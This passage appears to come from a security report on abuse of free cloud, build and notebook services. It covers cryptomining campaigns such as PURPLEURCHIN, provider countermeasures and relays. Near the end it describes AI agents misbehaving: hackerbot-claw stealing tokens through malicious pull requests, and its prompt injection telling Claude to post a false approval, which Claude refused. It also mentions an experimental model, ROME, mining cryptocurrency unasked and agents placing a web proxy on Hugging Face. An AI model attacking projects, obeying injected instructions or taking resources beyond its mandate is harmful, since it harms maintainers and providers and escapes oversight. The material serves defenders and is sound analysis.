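Sysdig based its estimate on Monero because the currency's price and difficulty are well known. The estimate's biggest weakness is that PURPLEURCHIN instead mined at least eight minor currencies, including Tidecoin, Sugarchain and Yenten. Neither Sysdig nor Unit 42 reported what the operator earned.

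The same measure gives a rough estimate for the whole campaign. Sysdig valued a free account on services other than GitHub at $7 to $10 a month. If every GitHub and Heroku account that Unit 42 found had used one month's free allowance, the computing would have cost $1.0 million to $1.3 million at list price. At $750 of computing for each dollar gained, the operator would have made between $1,400 and $1,800. Both figures would be higher if accounts survived for several months.

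TechCabal, an African technology news site, estimated a cost of more than $13 million by assuming that each of the 130,000 accounts left $100 in unpaid bills. That assumption is very unlikely to be right, because one of the largest unpaid bills that Unit 42 found was $190. An article that upnorth quotes was even less accurate. It put GitHub's loss at $100,000 per account, when Sysdig had put it at $15 per account a month.

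Free accounts earned miners far less in 2022 than in 2014. Ragan and Salazar's accounts each earned 25 cents a day, or $7.50 a month, while Sysdig estimated that a free GitHub account earned two cents a month. If the 2014 accounts mined around the clock, they ran for about 22 times as many hours each month and earned about 17 times as much per hour. Making $1,750 a week at the 2022 rate would require about 380,000 free GitHub accounts, all used to their limit every month.

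The operator was already working for pennies per account, so a penalty like Cijitter's might not have driven PURPLEURCHIN away.

### Play and run

The operator also used services that charge for computing. Unit 42 found accounts with unpaid balances and concluded that the operator had opened them with fake or possibly stolen credit cards. It uses the term "play and run" for the tactic of using paid resources until the provider cuts off the account, without ever paying the bill. Computer Weekly's *Cyber gang abused free trials to exploit public cloud CPU resources* compares the tactic to leaving a restaurant without paying.

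Freejacking is easy to combine with play and run. Many services take a card number at sign-up, offer some free use, and start charging when it runs out. An abuser with a worthless card can keep mining past that point and run up a debt, because the service has already accepted the card. Ragan and Salazar had counted this card check among the stronger defences.

Play and run is also more harmful than mining on a free allowance, because the provider loses computing that it meant to sell rather than computing that it meant to give away for other uses. If the card is stolen, its owner may have to dispute the charges.

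The operator earned very little from the computing it didn't pay for. At Sysdig's ratio of cloud costs to mining revenue for GitHub, $190 of computing would yield about 25 cents of cryptocurrency. At the better ratio that Lang found for TeamTNT, it would yield about $3.60. Unit 42 suspected that other unpaid balances were much larger, but gave no examples.

### Why the operator went to so much trouble

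Sysdig called the effort behind PURPLEURCHIN "abnormal", and Morin offered several explanations, the simplest of which is money. Most of the work went into writing the software, which the operator had to do only once. Adding another thousand accounts then took hardly any labour, so even a small income may have been worthwhile.

The operator's software supports this explanation. The dashboard calculated the earnings in each wallet, and Unit 42 found containers that traded the coins automatically. An operator who didn't care about the money would have had little reason to build either.

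The minor currencies may also have paid better than Monero would have. When few people mine a currency, a modest network of machines makes a larger share of the guesses and so earns a larger share of the new coins. LayerCI's WebDollar miner earned far more than two cents per account, though at that currency's peak price. But Morin judged that the coins PURPLEURCHIN mined were worth so little that the profit was minimal even at scale.

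Morin also suggests that the operator was practising. Minor currencies attract less attention from the police and security companies than Monero or Bitcoin, so an operator could test the system on them before moving to something more valuable. Sysdig had medium confidence that the operator was experimenting with different coins. But Unit 42 found signs of activity going back three years, which is a long time to practise, and free processors would have been useless for mining Bitcoin.

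Morin also raised the possibility of a 51% attack. Anyone who controls more than half of the guessing in a currency can rewrite its most recent transactions, and so could sell coins on an exchange, take the payment, then erase the transfer and keep the coins. A large network of free machines might reach a majority in a very small currency, and the theft could be worth far more than the mining. This would explain the choice of obscure coins. However, the operator spread the machines over many currencies at once, whereas an attacker would want to concentrate them on one. Neither Sysdig nor Unit 42 reported such an attack.

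Finally, the mining could have been a decoy. Morin pointed to APT32, a hacking group that put miners on its victims' networks in 2020 while it was spying on them. Defenders who found the miners might take them for a minor nuisance and look no further. The parallel is weak, because PURPLEURCHIN's miners ran on accounts that the operator had opened, where there was nobody to spy on.

Money therefore remains the best explanation, even if the amount was small. Michael Clark, who led threat research at Sysdig, told TechTarget that services like GitHub were in a difficult position because they want signing up to be easy, which also helps abusers. He expected honest users to pay for the abuse eventually, when build services raised prices or ended free plans.

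## How build services and application hosts responded to miners

Several providers had already done what Clark predicted. Travis CI cut back its free builds in November 2020, Docker ended free automated builds in June 2021, and Heroku announced in August 2022 that it would close its free plans. GitLab and GitHub kept free build runners but set new conditions for using them.

### Quotas and prices

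The simplest response to miners is to give each account less computing time. GitLab, which hosts code and runs builds, did this twice in 2020. In March, GitLab (2020) limited new free accounts to 2,000 minutes of runner time a month for each group of projects. In October, it lowered the limit to 400 minutes for all free users and sold extra minutes at $10 per thousand. LayerCI linked such cuts to rising coin prices, but GitLab told its users only that costs had grown along with the free plan. Mining may well have added to those costs.

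In *The new pricing model for travis-ci.com* (2020), Travis CI blamed miners and operators of Tor nodes for tying up its build queues and slowing builds for everyone. Tor hides where internet traffic comes from by passing it through a chain of volunteers' machines, so anyone running a Tor node on a build runner was using the runner as a relay.

Public projects that had been running builds for free on Travis CI now received 10,000 credits, enough for about 1,000 minutes on Linux. The credits did not renew, but a maintainer who used them up could buy more or ask support staff for an open-source allotment, which the company granted case by case. Travis CI later said it was confident that the changes had brought the abuse under control. That is plausible, at least because there was much less free computing left to abuse.

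A quota limits what a miner can earn from one account. Sysdig estimated that 2,000 free minutes at GitHub earned a miner about two cents. With 400 minutes on a similar machine, an account would earn less than half a cent, and the miner would need five times as many accounts for the same income. If software can open accounts as fast as PURPLEURCHIN's did, needing more of them hinders the miner only slightly, so a quota's effectiveness depends heavily on the checks at sign-up.

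Docker's Autobuild service, which turned a project's code into container images, had been free for seven years when miners arrived in large numbers. Docker (2021) reported that build hours doubled from their usual level in April 2021. If mining explains the whole increase, miners were using as much computing as all other customers combined. Docker had deactivated about 10,000 accounts for mining by the end of that month, but roughly 2,200 more miners appeared the following week.

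Docker announced on 7 June that it would remove Autobuild from its free plan on 18 June. Paying customers kept it, and Docker promised to contact members of its open-source programme so they could keep it too. Other free users had eleven days to pay or move. The developers of Tuleap, an open-source project management tool, decided to build their images on their own machines or on GitHub's runners. Miners could also move to another free service, so one provider's restrictions may have increased the load on the others.

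Heroku, which is owned by Salesforce and runs customers' web applications, said its staff were putting an "extraordinary amount of effort" into managing fraud and abuse of the free plans, and that it wanted to concentrate on customers whose businesses depended on the service. It did not mention mining, but Unit 42 later traced more than 100,000 Heroku accounts to PURPLEURCHIN, so mining was probably a good part of the problem.

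Heroku stopped offering free plans on 28 November 2022. Its announcement gave a starting price of $7 a month for running an application, and Heroku added low-cost plans that September. At $7 each, PURPLEURCHIN's Heroku accounts would have cost about $705,000 a month. Sysdig's figures imply that $7 of computing yields about one cent in coins, so no miner who paid the bill would stay. But some miners use a service and leave the bill unpaid, so a host that charges still needs some way to check payment cards.

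### Checks at sign-up

On 17 May 2021, GitLab began requiring new free users to enter a valid credit or debit card before they could use its runners (GitLab, 2021). It tested each card with a one-dollar authorisation but did not collect the dollar. The rule did not apply to existing users, paying customers, members of its education and open-source programmes, or people who ran builds on their own machines.

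This time GitLab gave mining as the reason. It described a "massive uptick" in abuse that raised its costs, slowed the service and kept its teams working around the clock. It called the card check imperfect, but argued that each new barrier makes abuse harder and more expensive. Ragan had recommended the same goal in 2014.

According to GitLab's *Help Trust and Safety mitigate crypto-abuse*, the card check helped at first, but by September 2021 mining was increasing again because some dedicated miners were getting many accounts past it. GitLab assigned an engineer for about a month to give its abuse team a way to see which accounts shared a card. The team could then use one bad account to find the others, and a member of the security team expected this to force miners to rely less on automation.

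The card check may be only part of the reason for the quieter months. Wayne Haber, a director of engineering at GitLab, told The Daily Swig that the scale of abuse varied with both coin prices and providers' countermeasures. Coin prices dropped sharply in May 2021, just as the check began, and had partly recovered by September. Those price changes alone could have produced a lull followed by a new surge.

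GitLab no longer asks every new user for a card. According to GitLab's *Identity verification*, everyone confirms an email address, users whom GitLab scores as medium risk also confirm a phone number, and high-risk users may need a card as well. This system resembles Ragan and Salazar's proposal to save the heavier checks for unusual sign-ups. GitLab also rejects phone numbers and cards that belong to banned users.

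### Approval by a person

Some miners could use other people's projects instead of a free allowance of their own. On GitHub, an outside contributor changes a copy of a project, called a fork, and sends the owner a pull request, which is a proposal to adopt the change. Many projects build and test each proposal automatically, so a miner could put mining code in a pull request and have it run before anyone at the project had read it.

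GitHub responded in April 2021 with two changes (GitHub, 2021). If a build from a fork broke the rules, GitHub would act against the account that held the fork, not the project that received the pull request. This addressed the kind of trouble BlueMatt described. GitHub also stopped running builds for first-time contributors until someone with permission to change the project's code had approved them. Each approval covers one version of the pull request, so a contributor cannot get a harmless version approved and then swap in a miner.

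GitHub attributed the surge in mining to rising coin prices and said it had already spent thousands of hours fighting it. It did not publish figures for mining before and after it introduced the approval step. That step protects projects from strangers more than it protects GitHub's own machines. PURPLEURCHIN's operator, for example, mined in projects owned by its own accounts, which had no independent maintainer to object.

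Maintainers disagreed about how burdensome the approval step was. On the mailing list of SciPy, a library for scientific computing, Ilhan Polat wrote that approving every pull request was tiring for large projects and that GitHub was pushing its burden onto them. Polat mentioned a proposal to require approval only for changes to sensitive files, but was not sure it would stop malicious code. In *GitHub actions restrictions*, Gommers (2021) replied that the new step was not too bad. In July 2021, GitHub (2021) gave maintainers more control over when they had to approve a newcomer's builds.

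By 2026 GitHub was also worried about a project's trusted contributors, because intruders were using stolen credentials to add build instructions that collected more credentials. On 28 July, GitHub (2026) announced that, in public projects, it would hold any build it judged potentially malicious until someone with write access approved it in a logged-in web session. Requiring a web session presumably makes it harder for an intruder who has only a stolen token to approve the build.

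GitHub has not disclosed how it selects these builds or how often it expects to hold harmless ones, according to TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* (2026). Maintainers again do most of the reviewing, and they may start approving builds without looking closely if the system holds too many harmless ones.

### Workload signals and network limits

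Providers can also judge a job by what it does, using the signs of mining that MITRE lists or a memory test like Cijitter's. GitHub said in 2021 that it had introduced dozens of measures to detect and prevent mining, but described few of them. GitLab keeps many of its own confidential so as not to help abusers, even though it normally develops its software in public. This secrecy makes sense, but it means outsiders cannot tell how well the measures work or whom they flag by mistake.

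The fixes GitLab published in 2021 were mostly basic. It made jobs fail once an account had used up its minutes, added a way to stop a user's running jobs when staff blocked that user, and kept blocked users' scheduled jobs from starting. GitLab had not designed its build service with hostile customers in mind, and much of the early work went into making bans take full effect.

Network limits restrict where a job can connect. A miner earns nothing if it cannot reach a pool or a machine that relays work to one. GitHub has begun testing the outbound firewall it planned in March 2026. Later that year, it reported that a technical preview recorded all outbound traffic from builds but could not yet block connections.

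Under GitHub's firewall plan, each organisation would observe where its builds connect, then list the permitted destinations and block the rest. This suits a company worried about an intruder in its own builds. To stop customers who are themselves abusers, GitHub would have to set the limits itself, which could break legitimate builds that download from unusual places.

### What the measures assume about the abuser

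Providers designed most of these measures around someone who wants money, needs many accounts and runs jobs for a long time.

| What the measure acts on | How it deters a miner | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Identity at sign-up | More accounts require more phone numbers or cards | The abuser needs many accounts |
| Quotas | Each account earns very little | The abuser needs a lot of machine time and cannot easily replace accounts |
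| Human approval | A maintainer can refuse the build | The abuser does not control the project, and the reviewer can recognise the problem |
| Workload signals | The provider stops or slows jobs that look like mining | The abuser works the processor hard or contacts a known pool |
| Network limits | The job cannot deliver its results | Honest jobs need only a predictable set of connections |
| Price | Computing costs more than the coins are worth | The abuser wants a profit and pays the bill |

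These assumptions fit PURPLEURCHIN well, but not the intruder at the mail-order firm. That intruder may need only one account for an afternoon, use little processing power, and be willing to pay $7 for a relay if the customer files are worth thousands. Quotas and prices that would make mining unprofitable would hardly affect such an intruder.

Identity checks deter miners by making it expensive to open many accounts. They still have some value against intruders, who may avoid them because even one phone number or card could help investigators find its owner. Human approval and network limits work whether or not the user is seeking a profit. A maintainer can refuse a build that steals passwords as well as one that mines, and blocking a connection stops a relay.

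Travis CI's complaint about Tor nodes shows that relays were already a problem for build services in 2020. Its one-off credits probably reduced the number of Tor nodes, because a node is useful to others only while it stays online. The credits would do less to stop someone who needs a relay only briefly.

### The cost to honest users

Large open-source projects were the first affected by the quotas. On the mailing list of EPICS (2020), a control system for particle accelerators and other large scientific instruments, a developer noted that one build could take about 190 minutes, and Travis CI's new allotment would cover five such builds. Geerling, in *Travis CI's new pricing plan threw a wrench*, described moving about 120 projects to the company's newer site in October 2020. The builds stopped on 2 November because the credits had run out before Geerling had seen the news about the pricing.

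Travis CI responded with the allotment of credits for open source, but maintainers had to ask for it and might have to ask again. The Eclipse Foundation, which supports hundreds of open-source projects, complained to its developers that projects had to "beg" for more credits. The foundation was already unhappy with Travis CI over declining service and a security flaw, so miners were only one cause of its dissatisfaction.

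In a forum thread, GitLab staff defended the cut to 400 free minutes a month by saying that more than 98% of users needed less than that. A developer asked how many of those users ran no builds at all. The staff member who replied acknowledged that some people used GitLab only to store code but gave no number, so the 98% figure is little evidence of how the cut affected people who relied on the runners. One team of six, which had recently switched to GitLab partly for its free minutes, was using nearly all of its 2,000. The 1,600 minutes it lost would cost $16 a month at GitLab's price, which is cheap for a company but less so for a hobby.

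A card requirement can exclude people. In GitLab's forum thread *Preventing Crypto Mining abuse on SaaS*, a student without a credit or debit card wrote that it was daunting to contact the sales team, which GitLab had suggested as an alternative for trial users. Another user's programming students, who lived in economically unstable countries, had been publishing their first web pages through GitLab but apparently could no longer do so because they had no cards.

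GitLab's main answer was that people could run builds on their own machines. This takes some setup for a professional, but a beginner has to install and maintain what a free build service was supposed to provide. GitLab also pointed to its open-source programme, but that only accepts public projects that have an approved licence and do not seek a profit, so it does not help a student with private coursework. In January 2022 GitLab dropped the card requirement for builds in groups that had bought minutes, which helped newcomers whose colleagues were already paying.

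Another user in the thread suggested a compromise of giving people without a card 60 minutes a month and verified users 400. A GitLab employee liked the idea but said GitLab did not yet count minutes for public projects the same way as for private ones. GitLab's current use of risk scores addresses much of the same objection, because a student it considers low risk needs only an email address.

Users who score badly may still be unable to complete verification. GitLab lists 36 countries and territories where its phone check is unavailable or may not work, including Bangladesh, Indonesia, Nigeria and Pakistan, and tells people there to try a card or write to support. But in *CI/CD pipelines blocked*, 2xthetabbtc reported that builds still would not start after a card was linked to the account, and that the profile page had no option to complete the verification.

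Heroku promised a programme for students and nonprofits, and credits for selected open-source projects. Like the exemptions at Docker and Travis CI, these help people who belong to a recognised group or can make a case to a company. Someone trying out an idea for a weekend usually can't do either. Under GitHub's approval step, such people don't have to pay, but volunteers have to spend time on approvals.

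### Rules and enforcement in 2026

Under terms in force since 27 April 2026, GitHub (2026) forbids customers to use its build system for cryptomining, for breaking into or disrupting other services, or for anything that burdens its servers out of proportion to the benefit. On GitHub's own runners, customers may not do anything unrelated to producing, testing or publishing the project's software. A relay or a store of stolen files would break this rule even if it used almost no computing. GitHub may monitor use, and its penalties range from stopping a job to closing the account.

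GitLab similarly defines abuse as using runners for anything other than their intended purpose, and gives mining, denial-of-service attacks and scraping (the automated copying of websites) as examples. Its free allowance is still 400 minutes a month, according to GitLab's *Compute minutes*, and public projects in its open-source programme use up their minutes at half the normal rate. GitHub has kept its standard runners free for public projects. It is part of Microsoft, which can probably absorb losses that would put a smaller build service out of business.

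Few figures on enforcement are public. GitHub's *Transparency Center* lists 8,829 hidden accounts, 182 restricted accounts and 30,371 disabled projects under appeals and reinstatements, and gives no separate figure for mining. PURPLEURCHIN's operator alone opened about 22,400 GitHub accounts in three months of 2022. If GitHub closes accounts on anything like that scale, these totals leave out most of them.

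## Notebook hosts, demo spaces and online judges as relays

Some people abuse notebook hosts, demo spaces and online code editors to send traffic from the provider's network address, or to put a file or web page on a domain that people and security software trust, rather than to get a lot of processor time. Security companies have published several cases of criminals exploiting a trusted domain. Confirmed cases of criminals relaying traffic through these services are much rarer, although researchers have shown that many of the services could relay traffic.

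### Online code editors

Many websites that teach programming let students write programs in an online editor and run them on the site's machines. In 2022 the security company Profero tested the editor at DataCamp, which had almost 10 million users. According to SC Media's *Cyberattacks possible with online programming sites*, Profero's researchers connected the editor to storage outside DataCamp and copied files from there into their workspace. They also ran Nmap, a program that maps the computers on a network, and uploaded a harmless file used to test antivirus software. An intruder could have used the editor in the same way to collect stolen files at DataCamp or to probe other companies' machines from DataCamp's address.

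The Tech Outlook's *The online programming learning platform DataCamp shows vulnerabilities* quotes DataCamp's reply that offering "a live computing environment" inherently carries some risk of abuse. DataCamp said it had taken reasonable measures and monitored its systems. It could not easily forbid connections to outside storage, because fetching data is ordinary in the work it teaches. SC Media suggests that attackers may already have hidden behind DataCamp, but it describes only Profero's own activity.

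Profero warned that other learning sites had similar weaknesses, and a team at Aalborg University in Denmark measured how common they were. In *A Bad IDEa*, Srinivasa, Georgoulias and colleagues (2022) found 2,269 online code editors, of which 719, or about 32%, failed all five tests of how well a site controls its users' code, such as whether it limits access to files and computing resources. The team mainly blamed poor configuration, which happens because sites want their editors to behave like one on the student's own computer. Editors that required a login were just as vulnerable as those that didn't.

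The team asked 50 owners for permission to run a test, and 18 agreed. Each editor then sent web requests to a server in the team's laboratory for five seconds. From the results, Srinivasa and colleagues estimated that 32 editors with 32 sessions each could send about 6 million requests a minute, assuming each session sent 103 requests a second. If 103 was the total for the five-second test, which the paper's wording also allows, the estimate falls to about 1.3 million. The team told the owners of the vulnerable editors about its findings, and knew of no criminals using them.

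### GitHub Codespaces

GitHub Codespaces gives developers an editor in their browser and a virtual machine to run their code. GitHub opened it to all users in November 2022, with some free use and no payment card required. Developers can give a program on the machine a public web address, for example to show a client a half-finished website.

In January 2023, Trend Micro's *Abusing a GitHub Codespaces Feature For Malware Delivery* warned that attackers could use the feature to distribute malware from an address with no history of abuse. Trend Micro built a working example but had not seen attackers use the method.

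By May Trend Micro had found real malware that relied on Codespaces. Its *Rust Based Info Stealers Abuse GitHub Codespaces* describes a program that posed as a computer game and stole passwords, card details and cryptocurrency wallets from Windows computers. The program uploaded the stolen files to a file-sharing site, then tried to send a summary and a link to a public Codespaces address. In Trend Micro's test the upload worked but the message to Codespaces failed, apparently because the machine there was no longer running.

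Surana and Hořejší (2024), in *From code to crime*, traced the address to a GitHub account and then to chat channels where the malware's developers discussed their work. One developer had posted a screenshot of code open in Codespaces. The researchers could not tell whether the developers were collecting victims' data there or only testing their program. Testing seems at least as likely, because a Codespaces machine shuts down after at most four hours without activity, so it would be unreliable for receiving victims' data. The researchers called this the first such campaign they had seen, and did not say how many victims there were.

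After the January warning, GitHub said it would ask users to confirm that they trusted a codespace's owner before connecting. The researchers later saw a warning when they opened a public Codespaces address in a browser. That warning should help people who are about to download something from a stranger, but it comes too late for someone whose computer is already infected.

### Malware and scams on trusted domains

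In late 2025 criminals used Hugging Face to distribute malware for Android phones. Bitdefender's *Android Trojan Campaign Uses Hugging Face Hosting for RAT Payload Delivery* describes an app called TrustBastion, which posed as security software and told users to install an update. The criminals' server redirected the app to a Hugging Face dataset containing the update. Once installed, the update let the criminals watch the phone's screen and displayed fake login pages for payment services.

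Bitdefender counted more than 6,000 changes to the dataset in about 29 days. The criminals produced a new version of the malware roughly every 15 minutes so that security software would not recognise the file. At that rate they would have made about 2,800 versions, so each version probably involved about two changes. Hugging Face scans uploads with an open-source antivirus program, which evidently did not stop the campaign.

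The dataset disappeared at the end of December 2025, but another soon appeared with the same malware under a different name. Hugging Face removed the malicious datasets quickly after Bitdefender reported them. The criminals had used Hugging Face only to host the malware, which ran on other machines and sent stolen data to their own server.

Criminals have used Google's Colab mainly to publish web pages. Sucuri's *Massive Google Colaboratory Abuse Gambling and Subscription Scam* (2023) describes notebooks that contained only spam. In 2025 the software company ManageEngine found notebooks that looked like installation guides for popular programs. According to its *QRSwapper analysis*, the criminals generated the text with a language model and published identical copies from different accounts. The download links led through several imitation websites to malware that replaced the QR codes for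 cryptocurrency payments with the criminals' own.

ManageEngine traced $29,271.60 in losses between July and early October 2025 and reported 60 victims. But 60 is the number of payments in its table, and some victims may have paid more than once. The two largest payments made up about 60% of the money. The total loss may have been higher, because the criminals kept changing wallets and also stole wallet passwords. ManageEngine reported the notebooks to Google, which began removing the links.

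Help Net Security's *Fake Gemini installer delivers Vidar infostealer via Google Colab lure* reports a similar case that the security company Darktrace investigated. A Colab page offered an installer for Gemini, Google's AI model, and sent visitors to another site for the file, which was malware. The page's Google domain made the offer more convincing. ManageEngine also suspected that Colab pages rank well in search results and are less likely to set off browser warnings. None of these Colab schemes needed Google to run any code.

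### Few confirmed relays

None of these reports documents a criminal sending an attack through a notebook host or demo space. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents did put a web proxy, a kind of relay, on a Hugging Face Space. Otherwise the best evidence comes from operators such as Travis CI, which complained about Tor nodes on its build runners.

Yuvaraj's *Combating tcp scanning on mybinder.org with the tcpflowkiller* describes a tool that stops port scanning on mybinder.org, a free notebook host for research and teaching. A port scanner tries many connections to find out which services on other machines respond, and intruders often run one before an attack. Yuvaraj does not say how many scans occurred, but the operators probably would not have built the tool if scanning were very rare.

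The small number of reported cases is weak evidence that relays are rare. Li and colleagues could count miners from outside because the miners left wallet addresses in public files. A relay leaves most of its traces in the logs of the provider and the victim, who seldom publish them. Google also refuses to explain how it detects abuse on Colab, because abusers could use the information.

### What each service needs from the network

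Whether a service can act as a relay depends largely on which connections its honest users need.

| Service | What honest users need | Usual limits | Could it act as a relay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online judge | The test input | No network access | Only if the isolation fails |
| Notebook host | Data and software from the internet | Outgoing connections allowed, with rules against proxies | Yes, until the provider notices |
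| Demo space | Visitors, and often outside data | Visitors allowed, some outgoing connections blocked | Yes, and it may look like a normal application |

#### Online judges

Stanford University had an automatic grader for student programs in 1961, according to *A Survey on Online Judge Systems and Their Applications* (2017), which calls security the key issue in designing a judge. A contest program only needs to read its input, calculate an answer and print it, so the judge can cut off its network access without affecting honest contestants.

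*Klear-CodeTest* (2025) describes a sandbox that does this for code written by language models. It runs each program in a separate network with no outside connection, limits which operating system functions the program can call, and removes its administrative privileges. In a comparison on 1,000 programs, the sandbox had a higher success rate and took less time than Firejail, a widely used alternative, so these protections need not make a judge slow.

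Network access may be harder to block when a judge grades AI agents. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) summarises earlier advice by Mareš, who studied attacks on contest graders: keep the grading software separate from the submission, run the submission in a sandbox, and let the two communicate only in a few defined ways. This advice assumes that a contestant submits a single program, but a coding agent submits a whole working environment that it has modified, and it may need to download software while it works.

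If the owner of the judge-like application on Modal had cut off its internet access, OpenAI's models could still have run code on it but could not have used it to attack Hugging Face.

#### Notebook hosts

A notebook host can't easily cut off network access, because a student may need to download a public dataset or install a software library. But a notebook that can open connections can also act as a relay, so the provider has to rely on rules and on noticing when someone breaks them.

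Google bans both free and paying Colab users from connecting to remote proxies. It also bars free users, but not paying ones, from controlling Colab's machines remotely, for example through a remote desktop. The notebook company marimo has a broader rule for its service, molab. Its *molab restrictions on use* (2026) forbids "exposing molab compute to outside traffic", and marimo may ban offenders without notice.

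Mybinder.org has no accounts to ban, since it lets people run notebooks without logging in. Its operators say in their *Usage guidelines* that they have tried to keep the service from becoming "a link in an attack chain". They use several limits:

- Each session can send only about one megabit of data a second, which makes it less useful for flooding a website.
- Sessions end after 10 minutes without activity, and the operators don't promise more than six hours.
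- The service keeps no files after a session, so nobody can use it to host malware for long.
- The operators block repositories that cause trouble, and keep visitors' network addresses for 30 days to investigate abuse.

The data limit works much better against floods than against relays. In one test, Srinivasa and colleagues measured traffic of up to 1,320 megabits a second from online editors. Matching that would take about 1,300 mybinder.org sessions at one megabit a second each. But one session is enough to read web pages or send commands, and in six hours it can transfer 2.7 gigabytes, more than many customer databases contain.

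Requiring a login would make abusers easier to trace. 2i2c's *Cryptnono for preventing cryptomining abuse* says most notebook services can require one, but that doing so on some services would unfairly keep people out. On those services, 2i2c, which helps run mybinder.org, instead uses software that detects and stops mining.

A stricter option is to let notebooks reach only websites on an approved list. In the forum thread *Bitcoin mining (abuse/security)*, an operator describes doing this for a public notebook service. This restriction could suit a course whose materials all come from a few known sites. It would be much harder at mybinder.org, where strangers bring their own notebooks and may need data from almost anywhere.

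#### Demo spaces

A demo space must accept visitors, and its application often needs data from elsewhere. For example, a visitor to a demo that summarises news articles enters an article's URL, and the demo fetches the page and returns a summary. As with a relay, the news site receives the request from Hugging Face's IP address instead of the visitor's.

Hugging Face can't use its limit on outgoing ports to distinguish this demo from a web proxy, because both use ordinary web traffic. It would have to look at what the application does with the pages it fetches.

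### Why blocking the service is costly

Suppose someone scans a weather archive from a notebook host. The archive could block the address, but a student might be using the same address to download rainfall records. If the host routes many users through a few shared addresses, one block could cut off a whole class. Even if each machine has its own address, the host may reassign it to someone else an hour later.

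A provider can lose its own network connection in the same way. Part of mybinder.org runs on machines rented from Hetzner, a hosting company that prohibits port scanning. Yuvaraj writes that such companies cut off access when they suspect abuse, leaving the notebook operators to fix the outage. One person's scan can therefore interrupt the service for other users. The operators stop scanning programs automatically, hoping to act before Hetzner does.

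A company faces a similar problem when malware on its own computers contacts a public service. Blocking Hugging Face would stop downloads like TrustBastion's, but it would also stop the company's researchers from downloading AI models. On Codespaces, each machine has its own web address, so a company can block a single machine, but the attacker's next one will have a new address with no bad history.

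Blocking by IP address is no better. Surana and Hořejší found that visitors reach Codespaces through a gateway rather than at the machine's own address, so blocking the gateway could cut off other people's projects too. The gateway also hides malicious machines from the search engines that security researchers use to find suspicious servers.

Companies can instead watch how their own computers behave. Darktrace caught the fake Gemini installer because the infected computer was behaving differently from normal. Bitdefender found that the many versions of the Android malware asked for similar permissions and communicated in similar ways. A company can also block notebook hosts only for staff who don't need them, since a block would barely affect an accounts department but would disrupt a team of data scientists.

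Mybinder.org can block traffic from other providers with less disruption to honest users than most websites can. It limits sessions started from most cloud companies' machines, because attackers could use those machines to start sessions automatically. Most of its honest users probably open notebooks in a browser at home, school or work, so few of them would notice. The weather archive can't do the same, because many of its honest users work on cloud machines.

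## Early cases with AI agents: hackerbot-claw, ROME and a cloud intrusion

In most cases so far, people wrote and ran software that followed fixed steps, to make money or hide their tracks. Between December 2025 and May 2026, researchers and security companies reported three cases in which an AI agent apparently chose the steps. Someone set up hackerbot-claw to attack open-source projects. ROME, an experimental model linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, mined cryptocurrency, and its developers report that nobody had asked it to. In the third case, an unidentified intruder seems to have used an agent to copy an internal database.

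### How hackerbot-claw attacked open-source projects

The GitHub account hackerbot-claw appeared on 20 February 2026. Its profile described it as an "autonomous security research agent" powered by Claude Opus 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, and included a request for cryptocurrency donations. Over the next ten days, the account looked for public projects with weak build instructions and sent them pull requests. Sharma (2026), a co-founder of StepSecurity, which sells protection for build runners, listed seven targets in *hackerbot-claw*.

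| Project | Outcome |
|---|---|
| awesome-go, a popular directory of Go software | The account ran its code and stole a token that could change the project |
| Akri, a cloud-computing project | The account ran its code |
| Datadog's configuration scanner | The account ran its code and added a harmless change on a separate branch |
| Trivy, Aqua Security's vulnerability scanner | The account ran its code, and an intruder took over the project |
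| Microsoft's AI Discovery Agent | The account probably ran its code, since a step that should take milliseconds took over two and a half minutes |
| RustPython, a version of the Python language | The runner began to carry out the hidden command, which then failed |
| ambient-code's platform | An AI code reviewer refused to follow the account's instructions |

Sharma counts four, five and six successful attacks in different places, and InfoQ (2026) counts five. The total probably depends on whether one includes the Microsoft and RustPython attacks.

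All seven projects were vulnerable because their build instructions ran outsiders' contributions with the project's own privileges. A runner that only tests a stranger's change doesn't need permission to alter the project. *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations* (Robinson, 2026), an advisory for the Open Source Security Foundation, recommended testing outside contributions without such permission, keeping those tests separate from the builds that publish software, and having a maintainer approve them first. GitHub had introduced an approval step for newcomers in 2021, but it evidently did not cover these builds. At Datadog, the account's code ran 17 seconds after the account opened its first pull request, too soon for a maintainer to have read the code.

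The account was after the credentials on the runners rather than their processing power. Most of its attacks tried to download the same script from one outside website. Sharma argues that limiting outbound access would have stopped the download. StepSecurity sells a tool that does this, but the argument is sound, and GitHub's planned firewall would have the same effect once it can block connections.

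### How the targets responded

Datadog, which makes monitoring software, published the most detailed report by a target. The company uses a language model to check nearly 10,000 pull requests a week for malicious changes. *When an AI agent came knocking*, by Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, says this system raised an alert 33 seconds after hackerbot-claw opened its first pull request on 27 February. By then the runner had already tried to run hackerbot-claw's command, but it failed.

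A second pull request 18 minutes later succeeded, and within about two minutes the account added its harmless change. Datadog fixed the build instructions some 11 hours after the first attempt. It learned of the attack quickly from the alert but did not stop it in time. The damage stayed small because Datadog's rules kept automated builds from changing the main version of the software or approving pull requests, and because the build had no important secrets to steal.

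The account also attacked AI systems that help maintainers. At ambient-code it replaced the project's instructions for Claude with its own, which told Claude to alter a file and post a false approval. Claude refused twice and warned the maintainers. Claude also refused two similar attempts at Datadog, where it helped sort incoming bug reports.

Datadog's limits on what a build could change also held, although Sharma calls Claude's refusal the only defence that did. At ambient-code, the reviewer had no permission to write files, so the attack would probably have failed even if Claude had believed the instructions. Such limits matter because models do not always refuse. Hamsen and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker with 100 attempts has a 21.7% chance of tricking Claude Opus 4.6.

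### Who took over Trivy?

The attack on Trivy did by far the most harm. In *Trivy wiped out after a supply chain attack by an AI bot*, Robert (2026) describes trying to update the scanner on 1 March and finding its GitHub project empty. Someone had deleted the published versions and replaced the project with an empty one. Many build systems that downloaded Trivy from GitHub stopped working.

Sharma blames hackerbot-claw for stealing the token that made this possible. But the maintainers' timeline, which Robert reproduces, points first to another account, which opened a pull request early on 27 February. Someone was misusing the token by noon, and hackerbot-claw's pull request came about 15 hours later.

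The maintainers suspect that the same person or group controlled both accounts, because the logs show the same country, software and token for both. BoostSecurity's *20 Days Later* (2026) also concludes that the other account probably stole the token. It found that Aqua Security's service account then created branches with the same unusual emoji name that hackerbot-claw used in its pull requests. Whoever ran hackerbot-claw therefore very likely had the stolen token, even if hackerbot-claw did not steal it.

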